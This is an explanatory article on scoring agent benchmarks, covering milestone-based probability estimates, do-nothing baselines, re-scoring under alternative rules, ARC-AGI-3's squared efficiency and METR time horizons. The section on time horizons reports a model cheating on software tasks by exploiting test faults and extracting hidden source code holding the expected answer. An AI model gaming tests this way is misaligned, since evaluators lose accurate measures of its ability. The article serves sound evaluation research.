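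A model's failure can also be a poor guide to what a later version can do. Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, since it had got stuck on the ordinary computer network. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the first range in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 completions on the first range could easily be luck, because two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much 37% of the time. Its completions of Cooling Tower, however, were new. AISI also notes that both ranges lack active defenders, so even a completion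 doesn't show that a model could attack a well-defended network.

### Multiply the success rates of milestones

Step counts don't give a probability of success. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities*, proposed a way to estimate one for tasks that an agent never completes. They divide the task into milestones, start the agent several times at each one as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates:

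P(task) = P(first milestone) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the second) × …

Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each in 10% of attempts. The probability of completing the task is 1 in 10,000, so an evaluator would need about 30,000 full attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. With 42 attempts at each milestone, or 168 in all, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at every milestone.

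Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They ran the agent 100 times on each full task and 100 times on each milestone, starting each milestone from a state that the agent itself had reached in an earlier successful attempt. When they counted a full run as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, nine of the ten true success rates fell within the method's 97.5% intervals. When they counted only the final answer, seven of the ten were above the intervals.

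Some of those misses are small. On one task the true rate was 76% and the upper limit was 75.3%, a gap that luck in the 100 full runs could explain. Other misses are much larger. The agent completed a scavenger hunt through text files 79% of the time, but the estimate was only 39% because the method leaves out ways to reach the correct final answer without submitting every intermediate answer correctly. Such routes are common in realistic tasks like debugging a large program.

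Only one of the ten tasks had a very low success rate. The agent solved it in 3% of runs, and the milestone estimate was 0.1%, thirty times too low. The other rates ranged from 25% to 96%, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the method works for the rare successes that Phuong and colleagues designed it for.

A more flexible grader can recognise other routes. *DataClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial data analysis, instructs the grader to give credit for a correct intermediate value whatever method the agent used. If the final answer is wrong, the grader looks for the earliest milestone the agent missed. It may also assume that an agent that reached a late milestone passed the earlier ones. That assumption is sensible when each result depends on the previous one, but an agent that guesses a late value could get credit for work it never did.

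Phuong and colleagues also proposed expert best-of-N, a method that uses human help. At each step, the model writes N possible next actions, and the evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gave them. An expert picks the first one that looks useful. If that action is in position i, the method multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first position and 1/12 for the third.

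This factor is far too low for easy steps, because it can never exceed 1/2 even when nearly every proposed action would work and it should be close to 1. In the simplest of Højmark and colleagues' tasks, the agent submits the number 1 and keeps doubling it, through eight milestones. It succeeded in 96% of ordinary runs, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%, which is (1/2)⁸. Estimates for the ten tasks were consistently too low and had little relation to the true rates. Adding trivial steps to any task would lower its estimate without making the task harder, so no simple correction can convert these scores into probabilities. Expert help is still useful for testing whether a model can produce the right actions at all.

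### What failing every milestone rules out

An agent may also fail at every milestone. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tests, two Gemini models made ten attempts at each of four milestones and failed all forty. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one trial. Ten failed attempts at the whole task would have lowered that limit only to 26%.

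*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the same forty failures to estimate how likely an agent is to succeed if it keeps trying, which depends on what it loses when it fails. If every milestone had a success rate of 8.8%, all forty attempts would fail 2.5% of the time, so the failures rule out any higher rate shared by all milestones at a confidence level of 97.5%. An agent that has to start again after each failure needs four successes in a row, and its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and its chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts.

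Both figures assume that the agent has to pass the milestones in order and that success at each one is no more likely in use than in the test. The second assumption can fail if successes share a cause. Suppose a model adopts a working strategy in 10% of its campaigns and passes both milestones of a task whenever it does. Separate tests would give 10% for each milestone and a product of 1%, but the true rate is 10%. The product can also be too high, because a tidy starting state prepared by a human may be easier to continue from than the state in which an agent leaves its own work.

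Multiplying success rates per step is more reliable when the steps are alike. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimated a model's success rate per step on a random sample of steps from a disk-moving puzzle before running the whole system. The error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks rose. Few agent tasks have steps this similar, so evaluators usually have to check whether the error rate is stable.

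### Find the true floor with an agent that does nothing

All these methods treat a few successes, or partial ones, as evidence of a capability, so even rare grading errors matter. If a grader wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 200, a model with no ability has a 78% chance of at least one apparent success in 300 attempts. PassUntil is especially vulnerable to these errors because it keeps sampling until the grader accepts something. When the success rate is near zero, evaluators should read the full record of every success and check that the model didn't exploit a fault in the test or find the answer in a file.

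Some tasks also give credit to an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately scores 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6.0% on the retail tasks. The benchmark checks the final state of a database and sometimes looks for required text in the reply. In some tasks the agent should refuse, for example when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, which is also the result when an agent does nothing.

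The do-nothing agent gets the same result every time, so its pass^k is also 38% for any k. A real agent's pass^k falls as k grows, so the do-nothing agent can score higher on reliability when k is large enough.

Subtracting 38% as though it were a guessing rate would create a different error. Suppose a real agent passes half of the airline tasks that require action and half of those that can be passed by doing nothing. It scores 50%, but the usual correction for chance lowers this to (0.50 − 0.38) / 0.62, or 19%, even though the agent passes half of the tasks that require action. Reporting the two kinds of task separately avoids this error.

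A do-nothing agent costs almost nothing to run, so evaluators can include one in any agent evaluation. They can also include an agent that gives random replies and one that returns all the data it can find, since the checklist also found tasks in τ-bench that such agents can pass. On tasks with partial credit, evaluators should grade the starting state. If 3 of 20 checks already pass at the start, an agent that scores 4 has added only one.

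### Check whether the agent can combine its skills

If an agent's partial credit survives these checks, passing a milestone is good evidence that the agent has the skill the milestone requires, at least from that starting state. It is much weaker evidence that the agent could complete the whole task, which also requires choosing the order of the steps, carrying results from one to the next and recovering from its own mistakes.

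Wang and colleagues tried to measure this gap in mathematics. They had a strong model divide each of their 354 problems into milestones, then gave six models eight attempts at each milestone alone. Each model also had eight attempts at the whole problem at each of three levels of help: none, a list of the milestones, and the list with all the answers. Each model solved every milestone at least once, but never the whole problem at any level of help, in 33–48% of problems. Removing problems with suspected grading errors lowered the range to 24–37%.

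These percentages don't apply to mathematics problems in general, because Wang and colleagues chose problems on which one model showed this gap. One success in eight is also a low standard for saying a model can do a step. The researchers left the last step, which combines the earlier results into the final answer, out of both the milestone tests and the help, so some of the failures may mean that the last step was itself hard. Single cases are more convincing. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, then received both answers and still failed the whole problem eight times. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved the whole problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

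How much the gap matters depends on the threat. If a skilled person can direct the model and do the steps it fails, the separate skills may already be dangerous. If the concern is a model that acts alone, evaluators need evidence about the whole chain. They can collect some of it before any attempt completes the task by testing neighbouring milestones together. Suppose an agent passes one milestone in 60% of attempts and the next, from a prepared state, in 50%. If the prepared state is a fair substitute for the agent's own work, 100 attempts at both in sequence should produce about 30 successes. If only 12 succeed, the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance, and multiplying the separate rates would overestimate the agent's chance of completing the task.

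## Re-score the same runs under other rules

An agent that never finishes a task may still pass most of its checks, so full completion and partial credit can give very different impressions of the same runs. An evaluator who has stored the runs can compute both, along with any other score that bears on the claim:

1. Keep the result of every item and attempt, including any measured quantity behind a pass or fail.
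2. List the scoring rules that someone could defend for the claim, before seeing what scores they produce.
3. Recompute every model's score under each rule.
4. Compare the levels of the scores, the order of the models and the statistical ties separately.

Many benchmarks don't save the measurements needed to re-score their runs. In one task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, the agent has to write a faster version of a slow database query. The test measures the new query's running time and compares it with a limit, but doesn't save the time. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found tests that compare a measurement with a limit in 18 of the 89 tasks. The released logs contained the measurement for only four of those tasks, so they ran 13 of the 18 again with four models. Three of the models tied when scored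 by pass or fail. On one task that all three passed every time, Claude Opus 5 had a median speed-up of 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the other two.

Different scoring rules can be equally defensible. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, counting gold medals suits a claim that agents match the best human competitors, while counting above-median results suits a claim that they match typical ones. *Rollout Cards* (2026) reports that the same submissions score 13.3% under the first rule and 34.2% under the second. On τ-bench, checking the final database instead of the agent's tool calls changed scores by 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HumanEval and on GPQA, a set of science questions, other ways of running the code or extracting the answer changed scores by only 0.6 and 1.0 points, respectively.

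Rankings can change with the scoring rule even when every rule is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) applied several proper rules to models that predict numbers from tables of data, and the rankings changed with the rule. It also cites a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which rankings under two proper rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, had a correlation of only 0.15.

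The fourth step keeps an evaluator from overinterpreting a reversal. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 single-turn banking tasks. The mean reward gives partial credit but falls to zero if the agent breaks a mandatory requirement.

| Model | Mean reward | Attempts with full marks | Tasks with full marks in all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 55.0% | 8 |
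| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 38.5% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 42.0% | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 34.0% | 1 |

Gemini scores higher than Opus on mean reward but lower on full marks, because 28 of Gemini's 200 attempts earned partial credit and only 4 of Opus's did. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the reversal is weak evidence of which model is better. The last column separates them more clearly. Its split of six tasks to none would occur about 3% of the time if the models were equally consistent, although an evaluator who looks at several columns will sometimes find such a split by chance.

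Evaluators can also check how many ranking reversals to expect from noise. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks whose tests accept some faulty repairs. When Dong and colleagues re-scored 30 agents with stricter tests, 8 of the 18 pairs of agents with neighbouring ranks and different scores changed places. Deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about eight pairs, so the number of reversals alone is not evidence that the stricter tests corrected the ranking.

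### Requiring every check to pass

Krsteski and colleagues re-scored three benchmarks that have several checks per task: HarveyAI-Lab (legal work), τ²-bench (customer service) and TheAgentCompany (simulated office work).

| | HarveyAI-Lab | τ²-bench | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per task, on average | 60 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Attempts that pass every check | 0.17% | 80.0% | 15.1% |
| Mean share of checks passed | 29.3% | 89.2% | 34.0% |
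| Attempts that pass at least half the checks | 30.3% | 98.5% | 35.2% |
| Agents | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Rank correlation, first rule against second | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.986 |

On HarveyAI-Lab, an agent that fails nearly every task under the all-pass rule passes 29% of the individual checks. Much of this gap arises because each task has many checks, which lower the all-pass score just as longer answers lower exact-match scores. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each of 60 independent checks would pass them all in 0.18% of attempts. A benchmark designer can therefore lower the all-pass score by splitting the same requirements into smaller checks.

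An AI judge marks the checks on HarveyAI-Lab, and its errors also accumulate across checks. If it wrongly rejected 2% of correct work, independently on each check, a flawless attempt would pass all 60 only 30% of the time. A law firm may well care only about finished work, but the all-pass score doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the agent and how much from the judge. The best attempts to review by hand are the 8.2% in which the agent passed at least 80% of the checks but still failed the task.

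The order of the agents hardly changed, but this result rests on very few successes. If each of the five agents tried all 1,000 legal tasks once, 0.17% amounts to eight or nine successes in total. With five agents, a correlation of 0.975 arises only when one rule ties two adjacent agents that the other rule separates and the other agents keep their places. Swapping two adjacent agents would lower it to 0.9. So two agents probably had the same tiny number of complete successes. Krsteski and colleagues warn that their correlations describe these runs and don't show how such rules affect rankings in general.

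OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, routinely reports both pass-or-fail and partial-credit scores. The first version of OSWorld scored tasks as pass or fail. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced partial credit, and a model rather than fixed code determines 11.53% of the score. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), OSWorld 2.0 has 108 workflows, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

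*Qwen-CUA* (2026) gives both figures for two models:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Mean credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% | 37% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Qwen-CUA's finished tasks contribute 18.5 points to its partial score, so the remaining 29.9 points come from the 81.5% of tasks it didn't finish. The larger model scores higher on both measures, but its lead in full completion is only about three tasks out of 108, which could easily be luck.

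Comparisons across papers are less reliable because the models and sometimes the tasks differ. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses an offline subset of 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks and counts one task as zero because its setup failed, which alone can lower the score by 1.2 points. Comparing a partial score from one paper with a completion rate from another would mix differences in agents, tasks and scoring rules.

### When ten tasks decide the score

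All-pass scoring and the mean share of checks both give every task equal weight. Rankings are much less stable under rules that weight tasks unequally. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied benchmarks that ask agents to make existing software run faster.

GSO has 102 tasks and counts an attempt as a success if the agent's change is correct and makes the program at least as fast as an expert's change. SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks and divides the agent's speed-up by the expert's, so a ratio of 1 means they did equally well. SWE-fficiency then raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001 and takes the harmonic mean of the ratios (the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio).

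A single very low ratio can sharply reduce the harmonic mean. An agent that matches the expert on 497 tasks and gets the minimum ratio of 0.001 on one scores 498 / (497 + 1,000) = 0.33, while an agent that achieves half the expert's speed-up on every task scores 0.5. A failure also lowers the score more when the expert's speed-up is larger, because SWE-fficiency treats a failed change as no speed-up. Failure gives a ratio of 0.67 if the expert made the program 1.5 times as fast, but 0.001 if the expert made it 1,000 times as fast.

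Chen and colleagues found that each agent's ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its SWE-fficiency score. For the agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for 33.6%, and leaving it out would raise the agent's score from 0.225 to about 0.34.

Eight agents appeared on both leaderboards, and the two official rankings disagreed on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs. Unrelated rankings would disagree on 14 on average. To separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the tasks, the researchers re-scored the stored results. Applying GSO's pass/fail rule to the SWE-fficiency results reduced the disagreements from 9 to 6, while applying the harmonic mean to the GSO results increased them from 9 to 11.

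They also tried a milder penalty by raising the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that a disastrous task counts only twice as much as one on which the agent matches the expert:

| Agent's model | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank | Rank with milder penalty | SWE-fficiency tasks on which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 212 |
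| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 | 185 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 | 38 |

Six of the eight agents changed places. By a count from the table, the milder SWE-fficiency ranking disagrees with GSO on only 3 of 28 pairs, so the extreme penalty accounts for much of the original disagreement. With eight agents, though, the difference between 3 and 6 disagreements means little. Chen and colleagues don't claim that 0.5 is the right minimum. A company that runs the agent's code on its own servers may want a heavy penalty for failures, but the ranking then depends mostly on about ten tasks.

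Re-scoring can't fix unreliable measurements. The researchers also ran the experts' changes three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The changes met their benchmark's original standard for a real speed-up every time on 39 of the 102 GSO tasks, 411 of the 498 SWE-fficiency tasks and 11 of the 140 SWE-Perf tasks. The typical expert change in SWE-Perf altered the running time by 0.03%, while repeated measurements of the same change had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

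### Scores that stop at a human reference

Pass/fail rules also make strong agents hard to tell apart when most of them pass. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which solutions receive a numerical score with no fixed maximum. Dong and colleagues re-scored stored runs of 145 models and counted the tiers they could statistically distinguish among the ten best. They went down the ranking and started a new tier whenever a model was significantly worse than the top model in the current one. Their test keeps the chance of any false split at about 5%.

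The top ten models form three tiers when ranked by contest score. If a run instead passes by reaching the median human contestant's score, they form only one tier, and five models pass 39 of the 40 contests. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, and pass/fail scoring discards the margin. Partial credit for runs below the median doesn't recover those margins.

An obvious remedy is a higher pass mark. The researchers tested this by splitting the models with known or estimated release dates into 46 from before 2026 and 95 later ones:

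| Score | Tiers in earlier top ten | Tiers in later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Clipped log-ratio | 2 | 3 | 0% |

The higher mark separates some of the newer models but puts most of the older ones at the floor.

The clipped log-ratio in the last row is the graded score that they propose. For a quantity J, such as a running time, with a baseline value and a reference value from an expert, the score is

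s = log(J / J_baseline) / log(J_reference / J_baseline)

Values below 0 become 0, values above 3 become 3, and an invalid solution gets 0. Suppose a program takes 80 seconds and an expert reduces this to 20:

| New running time | Speed-up | Pass/fail | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 seconds | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 16 | 1 | 2 |
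| 1.25 seconds | 64 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 seconds | 160 | 1 | 3 |

Dong and colleagues derive the logarithm from two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on whether someone measures in seconds or minutes, so it must be a function f of the ratio x = J / J_baseline. Credit for successive improvements should also add up, so f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Dividing by the logarithm of the expert's ratio then gives the expert a score of 1.

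The second requirement reflects a value judgment that going from 80 to 40 seconds deserves the same credit as going from 40 to 20, although the first saves twice as much time. Someone who pays for computing by the second might prefer to score the seconds saved. On ALE-Bench, however, the top 5% of tasks contribute 79% of the total under a linear score of that kind, compared with 11% under the log-ratio.

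The limit of 3 is for tasks where the expert barely improved on the baseline. Without it, if the expert's speed-up was 1.001, an agent that doubled the speed would score log 2 / log 1.001, or about 693. On SWE-fficiency, one such task would make up a third of the total score without the limit.

The new score helped mainly where agents had surpassed the pass mark. On MLE-bench, pass/fail separated the top ten into four tiers, while the new score gave only three because a few extreme competition results added noise. On SWE-fficiency, pass/fail and the new score both gave four tiers, while partial credit up to the expert's level gave five. On a set of tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, only 3.7% of runs beat the reference, and the released data don't include the margins. On AlgoTune, another code-speed benchmark, the new score increased the number of tiers from two to three. The main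 result, on ALE-Bench, is less precise than it looks, because with 40 contests the researchers are confident only that the top ten form at least two tiers.

### Why rankings survive in some studies and not in others

Krsteski and colleagues found stable rankings, Chen and colleagues found unstable ones, and Dong and colleagues found that many rankings have little statistical support in the first place. These results are compatible given which agents and rules each study compared.

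A rank correlation over a whole leaderboard depends mostly on agents that are far apart. With 18 agents, as on TheAgentCompany, swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on to the bottom would leave the correlation at 0.98. The reported 0.986 would allow seven such swaps. So a rule can preserve the broad order without ordering neighbours reliably, and most readers of a leaderboard compare neighbours. On SWE-bench Verified, the ten best agents span 3.6 points, and no two of them differ significantly.

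*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar contrast when evaluators use some of a benchmark's tasks to predict results on the full benchmark. Predicted rankings stayed close to the true ones (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96) even when the agents' scaffolds changed, but predicted scores became much less accurate.

Some pairs of rules also differ more than others in how they score individual tasks. An attempt that passes more checks does at least as well under both of Krsteski and colleagues' rules, and both weight all tasks equally. Averages can still reverse the order of agents, as with pass@k and pass^k, but strong agents tended to do better on both scores. The harmonic mean rewards avoiding very poor results, while GSO's pass rate rewards matching experts. The harmonic mean, SWE-fficiency's official score, is also noisy. When Dong and colleagues compared seven models on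 that benchmark, it put them all in one tier. So part of the disorder that Chen and colleagues found may be reshuffling among agents that the official score can't separate.

A different scoring rule can change the size of a model's lead without changing the ranking. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026), changing the question given to an AI judge reduced Claude's lead over Qwen from 8.33 points to 1.33 on the same web-browsing runs. Claude stayed first, but the smaller lead would matter to a customer deciding whether to pay more for Claude.

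### Squared efficiency in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. For each completed level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the level score is (10/100)² = 1%. Without squaring, it would be 10%.

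| AI actions (human: 10) | Unsquared ratio | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 20% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that the unsquared ratio is too generous because an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit. Squaring is also meant to penalise agents that try many moves blindly and to separate near-human performance more sharply from clearly worse performance. The table confirms that sharper separation, but it also shows that squaring makes weak agents harder to tell apart. Halving the number of actions from 100 to 50 adds 3 points, while halving it from 20 to 10 adds 75. If an agent steadily became more efficient, its score would rise little for a long time and then jump.

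The game score is a weighted average of the level scores. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, because early levels are easy and sometimes solvable by luck. The weighting and the square together make low scores hard to interpret. If all games had five levels, a score of 0.5% could come from an agent that matched people on the first level of 7.5% of the games and completed nothing else, or from one that completed only the first level of every game, with 3.7 times as many actions as people. Publishing the number of completed levels beside the score would distinguish these agents.

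The official leaderboard also stops an agent after five times the human number of actions, so the designers' example of an agent that takes 100 actions where a human takes ten would now score zero. The designers call the effect of this limit negligible, which is true for strong agents. But a weak agent that completed only the first level of every five-level game, using six times the human number of actions, would score zero instead of 0.19%, which is about what GPT-5.4 scored in total.

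The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* objects that the headline comparison uses different scales for people and machines. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of about ten people completed each one, however inefficiently, while the AI figures measure squared efficiency. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by people at the 25 public games, and by its figures 145 of those attempts (42%) completed the whole game. An average person would therefore score well below 100%, though people were still far ahead of the models tested in March.

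François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, has replied to the objection that the scores are low because the models had no software built for the games. He argues that a general intelligence shouldn't need special preparation for a task that ordinary people can do without it. He is defending how ARC Prize runs the models, not the scoring rule.

ARC Prize revised the rule within weeks. The human baseline had been the second-best player on each level, and in at least one level a lucky early choice allowed an unusually short solution. The new baseline is the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle players if their number is even. The maximum for a level rose from 100% to 115%, so that a player who does better than the baseline on most levels can make up for one poor level. ARC Prize puts the effect at about half a percentage point for both humans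 and AI. The published scores changed as follows:

| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Opus moved from third place to first. But the new rule can't explain all of these changes, because neither revision can lower the score of a stored run. The median player never needs fewer actions than the second-best player, and raising the maximum can't reduce a score. GPT-5.4's score still fell by 0.06 points, so something besides the rule must have changed, such as the runs or the model settings. Publishing the old runs' scores under both rules would have isolated the rule's effect.

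Anyone who re-scores the games also has to choose between two versions of the new maximum. The paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, so a level can score up to 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* cap the level score itself at 1.15. In a five-level game, an agent that scored the maximum on the first four levels would need 70% on the last level to reach 100% overall under the lower cap, or 36% under the higher one.

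### Time horizons and cheating

Sometimes the dispute is over whether an attempt counts as a success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and found that it cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

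METR reports results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. The horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
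| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solved the task as intended, but may underestimate a model that could have solved it honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model passed the test. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the others, and it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing models.

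The figures are so far apart because of how METR calculates a horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling assumptions. It amounts to

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the odds are 1, which means a 50% success rate. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β). If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 6 hours when β is 2, 3 hours when β is 1, and only 45 minutes when β is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in the length of task they complete reliably.

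An invented example shows how the treatment of cheating enters the formula. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3 of 10 | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| Discarded | 3 of 6 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Success | 7 of 10 | 37 hours | 87 hours |

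With the shallower curve, raising the success rate from 30% to 70% makes the horizon about 30 times as long. The two longest horizons in the table are longer than any task in METR's collection, which has none over 30 hours, so they depend on the assumed shape of the curve where there is no data.

The estimate is unstable for any model that succeeds on most of the tasks. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but it estimates that only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. When a model fails so few tasks, the position of the 50% point depends heavily on the curve's slope, which depends partly on very easy tasks. METR tested this by refitting the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better results on short tasks made the curve steeper, while its 80%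 horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Curve fitting is therefore another scoring step that can reverse the order of results, since better raw results lowered the 50% horizon.

METR (2026) pointed out in an earlier note that the 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent measurements, because the curve has only two parameters and can't fit its top and bottom separately. A gap in performance at one task length can also distort the result. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours.

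METR also re-scored stored runs without the publicly available tasks. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Replacing the logistic curve with reasonable alternatives changed its 50% horizon by a factor of up to about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Its confidence intervals already account for the choice of tasks, but not for the treatment of cheating, which changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20.

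## Report the result so that others can check it

METR published all three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on how cheating is treated. Evaluators can make any score easier to check by reporting what readers would need to recompute or question it.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The scoring formula, and which steps come before averaging | Two people get different scores from the same outputs. Speed-ups of 2 and 32 have a mean of 17, but averaging their logarithms gives 8. |
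| The chance level, and the measured score of an agent that does nothing | Readers mistake lucky guesses, or checks that pass from the start, for ability. |
| Counts as well as rates | A score of 0% could mean 0 of 5 attempts or 0 of 500. The 95% upper bounds are 45% and 0.6%. |
| An interval, and the source of noise it covers | Readers apply an interval for repeated attempts to a claim about new questions. |
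| One primary score, fixed in advance | Evaluators pick the score on which the model was luckiest. |
| At least one graded and one thresholded score | A pass rate hides partial progress, and partial credit hides the fact that an agent never finishes. |
| Results under the alternative rules | A conclusion that holds under only one rule looks firmer than it is. |
| Item-level outputs, where release is safe | Nobody else can re-score the runs. |

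Item-level outputs are useful even to readers who accept the scoring rule. Suppose one model gets 124 of 200 questions right and another gets 136. Calculated from these totals alone, the gap of 6 percentage points is 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence. If the models disagree on only 20 questions and the second model wins 16 of those, the gap is 2.7 standard errors. If they disagree on 100 questions and the second wins 56, the gap is only 1.2 standard errors. Krsteski and colleagues cite a finding that models with identical accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of items, so readers can't assume that two models with similar scores rarely disagree.

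Some outputs are too dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers can leave out hazardous details if they share them with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. A table of item scores without the questions or answers is often safe to release, and readers can use it to compare two models question by question.

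### Choose the primary score in advance

Suppose a model is no better than the baseline, and evaluators test five independent scores at the 5% level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false detection, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the evaluators publish only the score that produced a detection, readers will believe that the chance of a false detection was 5%.

Picking the best score also exaggerates the size of the difference. When there is no real difference, the largest of five independent results is on average 1.16 standard errors above zero.

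Scores computed from the same outputs are seldom independent. A lucky attempt that raises exact match usually raises partial credit too, so false detections tend to occur together in the same evaluations. This makes an evaluation with at least one of them less likely. For normally distributed scores and one-sided tests, the figures are:

| Correlation between each pair of scores | Chance of at least one false detection in five |
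|---|---|
| 0 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
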